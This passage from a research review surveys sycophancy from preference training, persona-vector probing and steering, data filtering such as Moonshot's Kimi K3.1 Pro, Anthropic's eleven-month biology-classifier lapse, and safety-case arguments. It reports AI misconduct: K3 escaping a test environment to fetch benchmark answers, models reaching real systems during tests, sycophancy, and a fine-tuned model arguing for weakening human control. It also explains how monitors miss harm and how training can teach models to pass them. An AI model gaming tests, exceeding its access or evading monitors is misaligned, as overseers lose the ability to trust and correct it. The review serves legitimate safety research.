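The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on the same test. DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, apparently including traits that no single answer shows.

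Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. If *s*₁ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers and *s*₂ the rate of the other, they predicted the trained model's sycophancy from:

ln(*s*₁ / *s*₂)

This accounted for 76% of the variation. For the original pair, the value was about 3.1, and the trained model gave in 35% of the time. When the labels were swapped so that DPO favoured the smaller model's answers, the value changed to −3.1 and the rate fell to 0.6%.

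Yang and colleagues saw OLMo 3's sycophancy score on factual questions rise by only about three points during DPO, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their simulated users pushed harder, with up to four rebuttals that escalated to citing sources, so the model was already giving in most of the time before DPO and had less room to get worse. Both groups found that DPO slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose developers had drawn answers from a larger pool of models.

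Whether preference training makes a model sycophantic depends on how the developer builds the preference data. A developer could remove every flattering page from pretraining and still bring sycophancy back through preference training.

### Persona vectors

If developers can't keep a trait out of a model, they can try to find it inside. Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits, and an automated procedure can extract one from a short description of the trait.

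Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the steps. The developer writes two opposing instructions, such as to agree with the user regardless of the facts and to correct the user's mistakes. The model answers the same questions under each instruction. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the developer discards answers that don't clearly follow their instruction. The developer then averages the activations over the remaining answers, at one layer, and subtracts:

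*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

A developer can then use *v* for monitoring or steering, like any other direction.

### Screening training data with a trait direction

Developers can also use a persona vector to find training examples likely to strengthen a trait. They compare each example answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. If the example answer lies further along the sycophancy vector, training on it will probably make the model more sycophantic.

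*Concept Influence* (2026) compares this method with influence functions, an older way of estimating how each training example changes a model. The test data came from collections, including bad medical advice, that are known to make models misbehave broadly. On every dataset, filtering by persona vector reduced sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model more than influence functions did. Vector-based methods also performed better on a Llama model of similar size.

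Screening worked much less well on the neutral-looking data from OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues built a direction from the difference between the model's activations before and after DPO, then removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that best matched it, but sycophancy barely changed. Other researchers had earlier used the same method on a different unwanted behaviour and reduced it by 63% by removing 30,000 pairs.

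The filter may have failed partly because of the direction it used. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a direction built from answers that openly voice agreement or disagreement steered the model more effectively. But a better direction might not have fixed the filter, because about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, and removing 60,000 left far more than that. If nearly every pair contributes a little to the trait, ranking individual pairs will not identify a small set responsible for it.

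Yang and colleagues used a sycophancy direction to score data from every training stage, including pretraining. Almost none of the thousands of pretraining samples scored in the top 2.5% overall. A developer who filtered pretraining data with this direction would find almost nothing to remove, even though the base models already tended to side with users.

The scores may partly reflect tone, though. The highest-scoring datasets were full of cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring were dry and factual. The researchers also built the direction from answers to two-option questions, so it may work poorly on ordinary web pages. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a page teaches no sycophancy.

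### Steering during training or afterwards

A developer may have to train on data that teaches something useful but also encourages a bad trait. One option is to subtract the trait's persona vector from the finished model whenever it runs. Another, called preventative steering, is to add the vector during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developer then removes the vector before release.

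Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers and, separately, on answers containing invented facts ("hallucinations"). Without steering, this raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores with the strongest preventative steering, and how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

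| Model and trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

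Preventative steering reduced the traits but left much of them in place, with little change in general knowledge or coherence. Steering the models as they ran brought every trait score below 6%. Their answers stayed coherent in most cases, but coherence fell to 40% for hallucination in the Llama model. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers steered the original models in the second test, and those had scored no more than 34% without steering. Tang and colleagues also kept preventative steering fairly low, stopping at a coefficient of 3. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) got its best results with the method at a coefficient of 5, in different experiments.

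Steering against hallucination changed the models' willingness to help with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination itself. Some of that change probably reversed earlier damage, since fine-tuning on invented facts seems to have weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller side effects, which varied between tests. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on another set of unsafe requests. Each figure comes from a single run.

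Tang and colleagues suggest that these vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. If that is right, a trait can be entangled with refusal without being rare in the training data, since none of the models had trained on data filtered to remove sycophancy or invented facts.

### Honest agreement and flattery

An honest model should agree with users who are right. A monitor for sycophancy therefore has to distinguish agreement with a correct belief from agreement with a belief the model knows is false, even though the two replies may be word for word the same.

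In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, honest agreement and sycophantic praise. Their questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, and they kept only those that the model answered correctly when no user had stated a belief. They calculated each direction as a difference between averages, as with persona vectors.

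In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for sycophantic and honest agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. There, the model represented agreement but not whether the user was right. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers each direction distinguished its own behaviour with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

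Steering confirmed that the model uses these differences. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed the other two by no more than about one point. The behaviours aren't always this separate. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed one kind of agreement by 7.9 points. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement still affected that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it affected the others.

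A single probe trained on a mixture of sycophantic behaviours may therefore miss some of them, and reducing false agreement may not reduce flattery. The results also suggest monitoring the middle layers, because an early-layer probe would probably flag honest agreement too.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows how easily a probe or steering vector can end up capturing agreement in general. Bajwa and Poesio trained sycophancy probes on the Llama model using the same collection of facts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on familiar subjects and 0.879 on arithmetic, which it hadn't trained on.

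These scores are less impressive than they look. Every sycophantic example was an agreement, and so were 29% of the honest training examples. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the 71% of honest replies that disagree, and would do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.86. The score on familiar subjects is well above that, but the arithmetic score is barely higher than an agreement detector would get if the arithmetic examples had a similar mix. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't separately test whether the probes could tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

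*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found the same problem in a steering vector, which captured agreement in general rather than only sycophancy. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time with casual prompts, 5% with neutral ones and 2% with ones framed for an expert. Steering reduced correct agreement on difficult facts by 30% with neutral prompts but only 3% with casual ones, so a developer who tested the vector only on casual prompts would have missed most of this reduction.

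Other groups disagree about whether these directions are useful for control. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did not find one that works for models giving in to pushback. It also summarises two more encouraging results. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering could work at a few attention heads in the middle layers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors for critical roles, which reduced sycophancy by 68% to 98% as much as a vector designed for that purpose and preserved accuracy when the user was right. So a trait can be easy to read in a model's activations but hard to steer at the same place.

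### Manipulation is much less studied

No published probe appears to have been shown to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. In the closest work, Jaipersaud and colleagues trained linear probes for persuasion on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 100 artificial conversations per class. One probe predicted whether a listener had been persuaded, and another identified the type of appeal.

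On conversations between language models, the first probe reached a perfect AUROC at the second-to-last turn. On real conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, it did best around the middle, when people usually announced their decision. This suggests that the probe mostly responded to the listener's reply. In one case its score rose when a person who had refused to donate ended with "Have a nice day!" A monitor like this could show that someone was persuaded, but not whether the argument was fair.

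Detecting manipulative language might not be enough either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and in one condition also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. So even a probe that counted these tactics perfectly could poorly predict which conversations did the most harm.

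*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tried to persuade a sceptical user without being instructed to. Steering the model with persona vectors for evil, sycophancy or hallucination made no consistent difference, and neither did steering it with a vector built from examples of persuasion. Either the vectors were poor or this tendency doesn't follow a single direction in the model's activations.

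Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers took about 1,000 persuasive arguments on harmless topics, removed all 280 that used deception, and trained the model on the rest. The model then argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%, and for weakening human control of AI in 33%, up from 25%. It also argued for plainly harmful acts, such as kidnapping, in 4% of cases, up from zero.

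This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to filter out manipulation, because the researchers had already removed the deceptive arguments and what remained still taught the model to argue for harmful claims. But it does not show that the model became manipulative, because the test counted any one-sided attempt to persuade. The researchers also trained only one small model, with a single random seed.

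### Would a filter make these traits harder to detect?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied the amount of flattery, persuasion or manipulation in pretraining data and then measured how well a probe detects the trait. The toxicity experiments can't fill this gap, because a rating tool can pick out toxic pages but nothing comparable exists for flattery. Tice and colleagues varied what models read about AI and included sycophancy in their two-choice tests, but they didn't train probes.

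The closest evidence comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted persona vectors from OLMo 3 at 17 points in its training. Usable vectors for some traits appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in training could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions. The angle between them was therefore large, but the similarity was far above chance for a space with thousands of dimensions. Results were similar in a second model, although its earliest available version was 1.4% of the way through training.

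A filter might still be able to remove enough text to prevent these directions from forming. The researchers changed how much text the model had read, but not the kind of text. The first 0.22% of the data was a varied sample of web text, presumably with its usual share of flattery, so a model trained on very little flattery might develop a weaker direction or a different one. The researchers also measured steering rather than monitoring, and a vector that steers well may not make a good monitor.

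Filtering out facts might affect sycophancy monitoring more directly than filtering out flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated sycophantic agreement from honest agreement only on questions that the model could answer. Suppose a model trained without medical text agrees with a user's false belief about a drug. The model may not know that the belief is false, so its activations might look the same as in honest agreement. A sycophancy probe would then not flag the agreement, even though the user would still be misled. Researchers could test this on existing filtered models by comparing a probe's results on false claims about the withheld subject with its results on false claims about other subjects.

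## Deployed models: removing knowledge or guarding access to it

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing cyberattack material from its training. Anthropic instead restricted access to dangerous knowledge when it released one underlying model under two names that November. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

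Neither company appears to have compared how well monitors work on filtered and unfiltered versions of its model. But the Moonshot release includes a rare measurement of how much ability remains in a very large model after filtering, and Anthropic has disclosed what happened when its safeguards were off.

### Which training Moonshot filtered

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's "training corpus" and from its reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", its predecessor, so "training corpus" here does not mean the pretraining data. K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining.

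According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its midtraining data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

None of these accounts mentions a filter on K3's pretraining data, and K3 probably learned a good deal about computer security from the manuals, forum posts and code in that data. The release therefore tests filtering only in the later stages of training. It can't show what a model of this size could do if it had never been trained on that material.

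### Why the score fell so little

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. For each task, the model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

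The drop looks small partly because of how the test works. Scores above 90% leave little room for differences, and the cuts did double the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If the attempts were independent, a score of *s* after three of them would mean a success rate per attempt of:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/3)

This gives about 54% per attempt without the cuts, 43% with them, and 13% for K3 if it also had three attempts. On this scale the cuts cancelled 28% of the improvement in hacking over K3, compared with 17% on the headline scores, so most of the improvement remained by either measure. These figures are rough, because tasks vary in difficulty and so the attempts aren't really independent.

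Some of what survived could come from security material the filter missed. But K3.1 Pro could have become much better at hacking even if the filter missed nothing. Exploiting a flaw takes skill at reading code, planning and recovering from mistakes, and general coding practice improves all of these. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model needs to remember less. Basic security knowledge was probably in K3's weights already, and better post-training may have taught the model to use it. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would have to repeat the post-training on a base model that had never read about security.

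In the biology experiments, training on Wikipedia articles didn't give O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models the knowledge they lacked. But K3's hacking score more than doubled after training from which Moonshot had tried to remove security material. A model can't deduce most facts about pathogens, but a good programmer can work out a lot about how to break a program. The distinction between knowledge and propensity doesn't fit hacking well, because hacking is largely a skill and overlaps with skills that developers want their models to have.

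Removing hacking material also does not determine whether a model will use the skills it has. Constantin mentions that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### What someone could train back in

Testing a model as released can miss abilities that further training would bring out, as K3 illustrates. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran in July. According to TechInformed, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable comparison models succeeded in 20 tasks on average.

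Three months later, K3's successor solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test. This test differs from the other one, so the scores aren't comparable, but K3 also did poorly on it, scoring 33.3%. Moonshot attributes the gains to a large increase in post-training computation. It has also released K3's weights, so others could try to improve K3 in the same way, but few could afford the computation.

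A developer can estimate this risk before a release. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* introduced malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own open-weight model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous area. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way in biology, where the model could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it worked on hacking challenges. It then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

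The version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts gives a rough idea of what such a test would find. Someone who added similar security data back and trained for long enough could presumably get close to 90.5%. The amount of training required matters more than the final score, but Moonshot's published scores don't show it.

The same two versions would be very useful for studying monitoring, because they share a base model and differ mainly in their security data. Researchers could train the same probe on both and compare how well it recognises attacks. The version available to the public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is the filtered one, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Outsiders can compare it with K3, but those two models differ in much more than security data.

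Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the 9.5-point drop from the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from about five points above that model to about five points below it. The drop can therefore matter for Moonshot's aim even though K3.1 Pro is still very good at hacking.

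The cuts also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the person intends to fix it or exploit it, so a filter can't easily remove one use and keep the other.

### Guarding a hosted model

Anthropic gives some users more access than others to the same underlying model. It can do this because its customers send their messages to a hosted model and never receive the weights. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power.

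A company that hosts a model can guard it with a text classifier, usually a separate, smaller language model that reads the user's message, the reply or both, and estimates the probability that the exchange breaks a rule. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system can stop the reply and record the exchange for review. Since the classifier reads only text, the company can improve or replace it without retraining the model it guards.

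An activation probe costs much less to run, but the company has to recheck and perhaps retrain it whenever the model's weights change. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine the two methods, and so does Anthropic.

None of this protects a downloaded model, because the person running it can leave out the classifier and the probe. AsiaOne points out that the developer also becomes less able to restrict access or update safeguards once copies have spread. Moonshot also offers K3.1 Pro through its own apps, where it could run monitors, but a user it blocked there could download the weights instead.

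A model's refusals come with its weights, but they may not offer much protection. According to TechInformed, the British and American agencies found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The agencies tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off, though these are on in the public versions. The successes on 20 of 41 tasks therefore measure what those models can do when nothing outside the model blocks them. A hosted model can keep this much dangerous ability, so its safety depends heavily on its safeguards running.

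### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. In a Risk Report of 14 August 2026, it disclosed that these classifiers hadn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, which contractors used to talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

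A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer and could be found later only by searching the raw transcripts. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations rather than just choose between fixed answers.

Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less capable attackers it considers. It added that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. Access programmes such as the one for Mythos 5.2 also depend on vetting people. The contractor case shows that a company can lose both kinds of protection at once, though it is not evidence that Anthropic vets Mythos users poorly.

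To look for misuse, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses in a model by trying to get harmful output from it. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

The small remainder suggests that few contractors openly asked for dangerous help. It is weaker evidence about careful attackers, because the review was itself a kind of monitor and might have missed a well-disguised request.

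The dangerous knowledge stayed in the models, and one wrong setting removed the protection. If Anthropic had withheld that knowledge from pretraining, the same mistake would probably have exposed less. The benefit might have been modest, though, since Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic removed only part of the weapons knowledge.

However, hosting made the mistake easier to deal with, because Anthropic still had the transcripts and could search them a year later. If Moonshot discovered that its filter had missed something important, it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded and would have no record of how they had used them.

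### What a monitor adds to the model's own refusals

Even a monitor that runs on every message may add less protection than its test scores suggest. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that several kinds of monitors caught a smaller share of the harmful requests a model would answer than of those it would refuse anyway.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined what probes for harm are actually reading. They describe a probe's score as a mixture:

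score = *a* × judgement + *b* × plan + noise

The judgement reflects how harmful the request seems to the model, and the plan reflects how likely the model is to refuse. A probe that mostly reads the plan can look accurate because well-trained models refuse many harmful requests. But it can't catch a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse, which is when the developer most needs the probe.

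To separate the two, Mishra and colleagues gave 15 models the same prompts and looked at cases where the models disagreed about whether to refuse. Every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts. When one model refuses a prompt and another answers it, a score based only on the prompt's content should be about the same for both, but a score based on the plan should be higher for the model that refuses. The researchers measured this difference with a statistic that is zero for any score the two models share and 0.45 to 0.49 for each model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

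The results depended on where the probe read the activations. At the end of the user's request, the score mostly reflected judgement, but the probes did no better than text-only classifiers trained on the same examples. Just before the reply, when a plan has had time to form, the activation score caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's refusals at the same false-alarm rate.

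The 12-point gain is less useful than it looks because the score followed the model's own decision to refuse. Part of the gain also came from crediting the monitor with catching requests that the model had already refused or hedged on, in words the researchers' automatic check didn't recognise.

A monitor's detection rate can mislead because it includes requests the model would refuse anyway. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 harmful requests, and a monitor flags 44. If the model refused 28 of those 44, the monitor catches only 16 that the model would have answered. Another monitor might flag only 35 requests, including 25 that the model would have answered. It would prevent more harm despite its lower detection rate.

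### What would change if the model were filtered

None of these monitoring studies used a filtered model, so what follows is inference. Filtering the guarded model's pretraining data can't weaken a separate text classifier, because the classifier never reads that model's activations. The classifier would lose accuracy only if its own training had left out the subject. If probes at the end of a request do no better than text classifiers, a developer whose probes got worse could recover much of the loss by relying more on text classifiers. The main drawback would be extra computation, though accuracy might also fall if the developer no longer had two methods that make different mistakes.

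Any change that filtering made to a model's refusals would also affect a probe that reads the model's plan. For example, a model might refuse medical questions because the subject is unfamiliar, as Rathi and Radford's token-removal model may have done. The probe might then flag almost any medical question, whether or not the user meant harm.

Filtering also changes which of the monitor's misses matter, because a filtered model may answer a dangerous question incorrectly. Karne counts the requests that a model answers, but a fairer measure would count the harmful requests that the monitor misses and the model answers usefully.

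Suppose an unfiltered model gives useful answers to 240 harmful requests and the monitor catches 40% of them, so 144 get through. Now suppose filtering reduces the useful answers by a tenth, to 216. Moonshot's cuts lowered its test score by roughly the same proportion. If filtering also lowered the monitor's detection rate to 33%, about 144 useful answers would still get through, and the developer would have gained nothing. A much stronger filter might leave only 24 useful answers, in which case the developer would be better off even if the monitor caught none of them.

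The worst combination would therefore be a filter that removed little knowledge but did a lot of damage to the monitor. Moonshot's approach probably avoids that damage. If K3's pretraining data included plenty about computer security, K3.1 Pro should still represent the subject clearly, and later training may not have changed that representation much. A filter applied late may leave both the ability and the internal signal that a probe needs. Filtering pretraining data would remove more of the knowledge but would also put the signal at greater risk.

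A developer may have only a few examples of a new form of misuse with which to train a probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* suggests that a few may be enough, but its experiments included only cases where the model already knew the right answer. The spam test used only emails that the model classified correctly when asked directly, and the honesty test used only questions that it answered correctly before the researchers pressured it to lie. A filtered model would fail many such checks on the withheld subject, so the results may not apply to it.

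Filtering would also make it harder to copy the researchers' method of expanding their data with examples written by a language model. When they had one to ten real examples of spam, doubling the set with synthetic ones helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes started to learn the writing model's style. A model without the relevant knowledge would be poor at writing realistic examples of dangerous requests and answers. A company that filters its public model may therefore still want an unfiltered one, with restricted access, to help build the monitors.

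## What each approach can support in a safety case

Before releasing a model, a developer has to turn results like these into an argument that other people can check. Filtering and monitoring support different parts of that argument. If filtering also weakens the monitor, a developer who counts the full benefit of each will overstate how much protection they provide together.

### Four kinds of argument

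In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with nobody watching it. In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestricted model might cause the harm but claims that safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model reliably behaves well even though it could cause the harm. In a deference argument, meant for much more powerful systems, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have already earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in this order as models become more capable.

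A low test score isn't enough to show that a model is unable to cause harm. A red team first works out how someone could use the model to cause harm if nothing restricted it. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out the real plan would pass. The model has to fail these tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to succeed, and the developer has to show that this fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. The red team also has to be roughly as good as real attackers, who may connect the model to software the team never considered.

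Control arguments follow the same pattern with the safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues assume that some users will pursue the best strategy open to them, so a good average detection rate isn't enough. Trustworthiness arguments rest on tests of behaviour, which may miss problems because users may collectively try much harder than the testers did to find a jailbreak, and because some inputs that occur in use are too rare to come up in testing.

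Real safety cases mix these arguments. In its August 2026 assessment of misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an inability claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also makes a trust claim, that severe, pervasive misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Its control claim is weaker, since Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

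### What the four methods can claim

| Method | Claim it could support | Evidence the claim needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Inability: the model lacks certain knowledge | Low scores on tests without guessing shortcuts, before and after further training | Supplied documents, search tools, training on the missing text, or skills the model can build from other data |
| Unlearning | Control: the model won't produce the knowledge in its present state | Comparison with a retain-only model, and slow relearning | Fast recovery after further training, even on harmless text |
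| Probing | Control: the operator catches most harmful use | Detection at a low false-alarm rate, on requests the model would answer, against attackers who adapt | Untested kinds of behaviour, a disabled probe, training against the probe, or downloaded weights |
| Steering | Control: the model behaves better while steering is on | Behaviour tests on varied prompts, including tests for side effects | Disabled steering, damage to refusals, traits that no single direction captures, or downloaded weights |

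Clymer and colleagues also count unlearning as control, even though it changes the weights. The evidence supports this classification, because most of the unlearned models that Song and colleagues audited still held traces of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. A developer who could show that an unlearned model relearns this knowledge as slowly as a retain-only model learns it could begin to make an inability argument.

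Filtering could also support a trustworthiness argument if it removes text about misbehaving AI. This support is weak so far because post-training more than halved the advantage of Tice and colleagues' filtered model.

Filtering might undermine one kind of trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues describe a strategy in which the developer reads a model's internal representation of whether its own actions are safe, then argues that the model considers them harmless. A model that never learned why a procedure is dangerous could pass this check and still help with the procedure, because the check would accurately detect that the model considers its help harmless when it isn't. This strategy therefore depends more on whether the model knows what is dangerous than on whether a probe can recognise the subject.

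### An open-weight model

A developer who releases a model's weights can't count on users to run the developer's monitors, so the safety case has to rest mostly on showing that the model is incapable of giving dangerous help. A developer who filtered the pretraining data as O'Brien and colleagues did might claim that the model can't help anyone with the biology that was filtered out.

The published results support the first steps of an inability argument. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the cloze test, which could serve as a proxy task. After further training on relevant papers, they improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. However, an inability argument requires the model to keep failing, and a model can score below another and still be useful.

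Further training also takes little compute, so the developer must assume that attackers would struggle to collect the withheld documents. That assumption is false for protein sequences, which are mostly public, but more plausible for scattered technical text.

A developer who withholds dangerous knowledge from pretraining can claim only that the model lacks that knowledge when unaided. Supplying a document can give the model the knowledge without any training, and anyone running an open-weight model can connect it to a search tool. Adding circuit breaking does not extend the claim, because it failed against documents combined with further training.

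Clymer and colleagues ask developers to state a deployment window, the period that a safety case covers, and to have the case reassessed before extending it. For open weights, that window has no end, so the claim also has to hold up against training methods, search tools and published papers that don't exist yet.

The developer can still make a comparative claim, that the release adds little to what people can already do with other models and public documents. Moonshot could make this claim for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is clearly able to hack but scored below a rival open model. A comparative claim is much easier to support than a claim of inability. It also gets easier with every release, because each new open model raises the baseline for the next one.

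### A hosted model

A company that hosts the same filtered model can use control where inability fails. Its safety case then covers the whole system, including the classifiers and the staff who review alarms. The case also depends on assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody steals the weights and that no customer can use a fine-tuning service to restore the missing knowledge.

The filter covers people who ask for help without supplying any material, and the monitor has to cover people who supply a document. How well the filter does this in a large model is uncertain, since Anthropic's filtering experiment reduced the model's above-chance score on weapons questions by only about a third.

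Published results support part of that second claim. Rathi and Radford's results with medical probes suggest that a probe could pick out messages on the withheld subject, and a separate, unfiltered model could then judge which ones are harmful. But no published study reports how often a monitor on a filtered model catches dangerous documents with few false alarms, so the company would still lack an important piece of evidence.

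The company must also show that its red team is good enough. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it set itself the goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many as all of them combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met this goal, based on a comparison of an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is better evidence than a claim that testers tried hard and found little, but it doesn't establish how the classifiers would fare against a state-sponsored team, which Anthropic gave as one reason for wanting the system.

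Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. In an October statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. So the safeguards catch something, but a count of blocked attempts can't show how many others got through.

### Where a monitoring claim breaks

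Every control argument assumes that the safeguards are running. Anthropic's biology classifiers failed to cover its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this led the company to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. No test of the classifiers' accuracy would have exposed the error, which was in an assumption about where they ran.

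Searching records afterwards depends on a similar assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

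A model may also behave in ways that the probe's developers never tested. Natarajan and colleagues' standard deception probe detected instructed lies almost perfectly but detected sandbagging barely better than chance. A safety case that cited only the first result would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about how well the probe detects other kinds of deception.

Finally, training can teach a model to pass the monitor, as happened with fixed probes. Similarly, if a grader sees a model's written reasoning and rewards the model for how it looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A developer that relies on a monitor therefore has to document how it trained the model as well as how the monitor scored.

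### How far developers can rely on monitoring now

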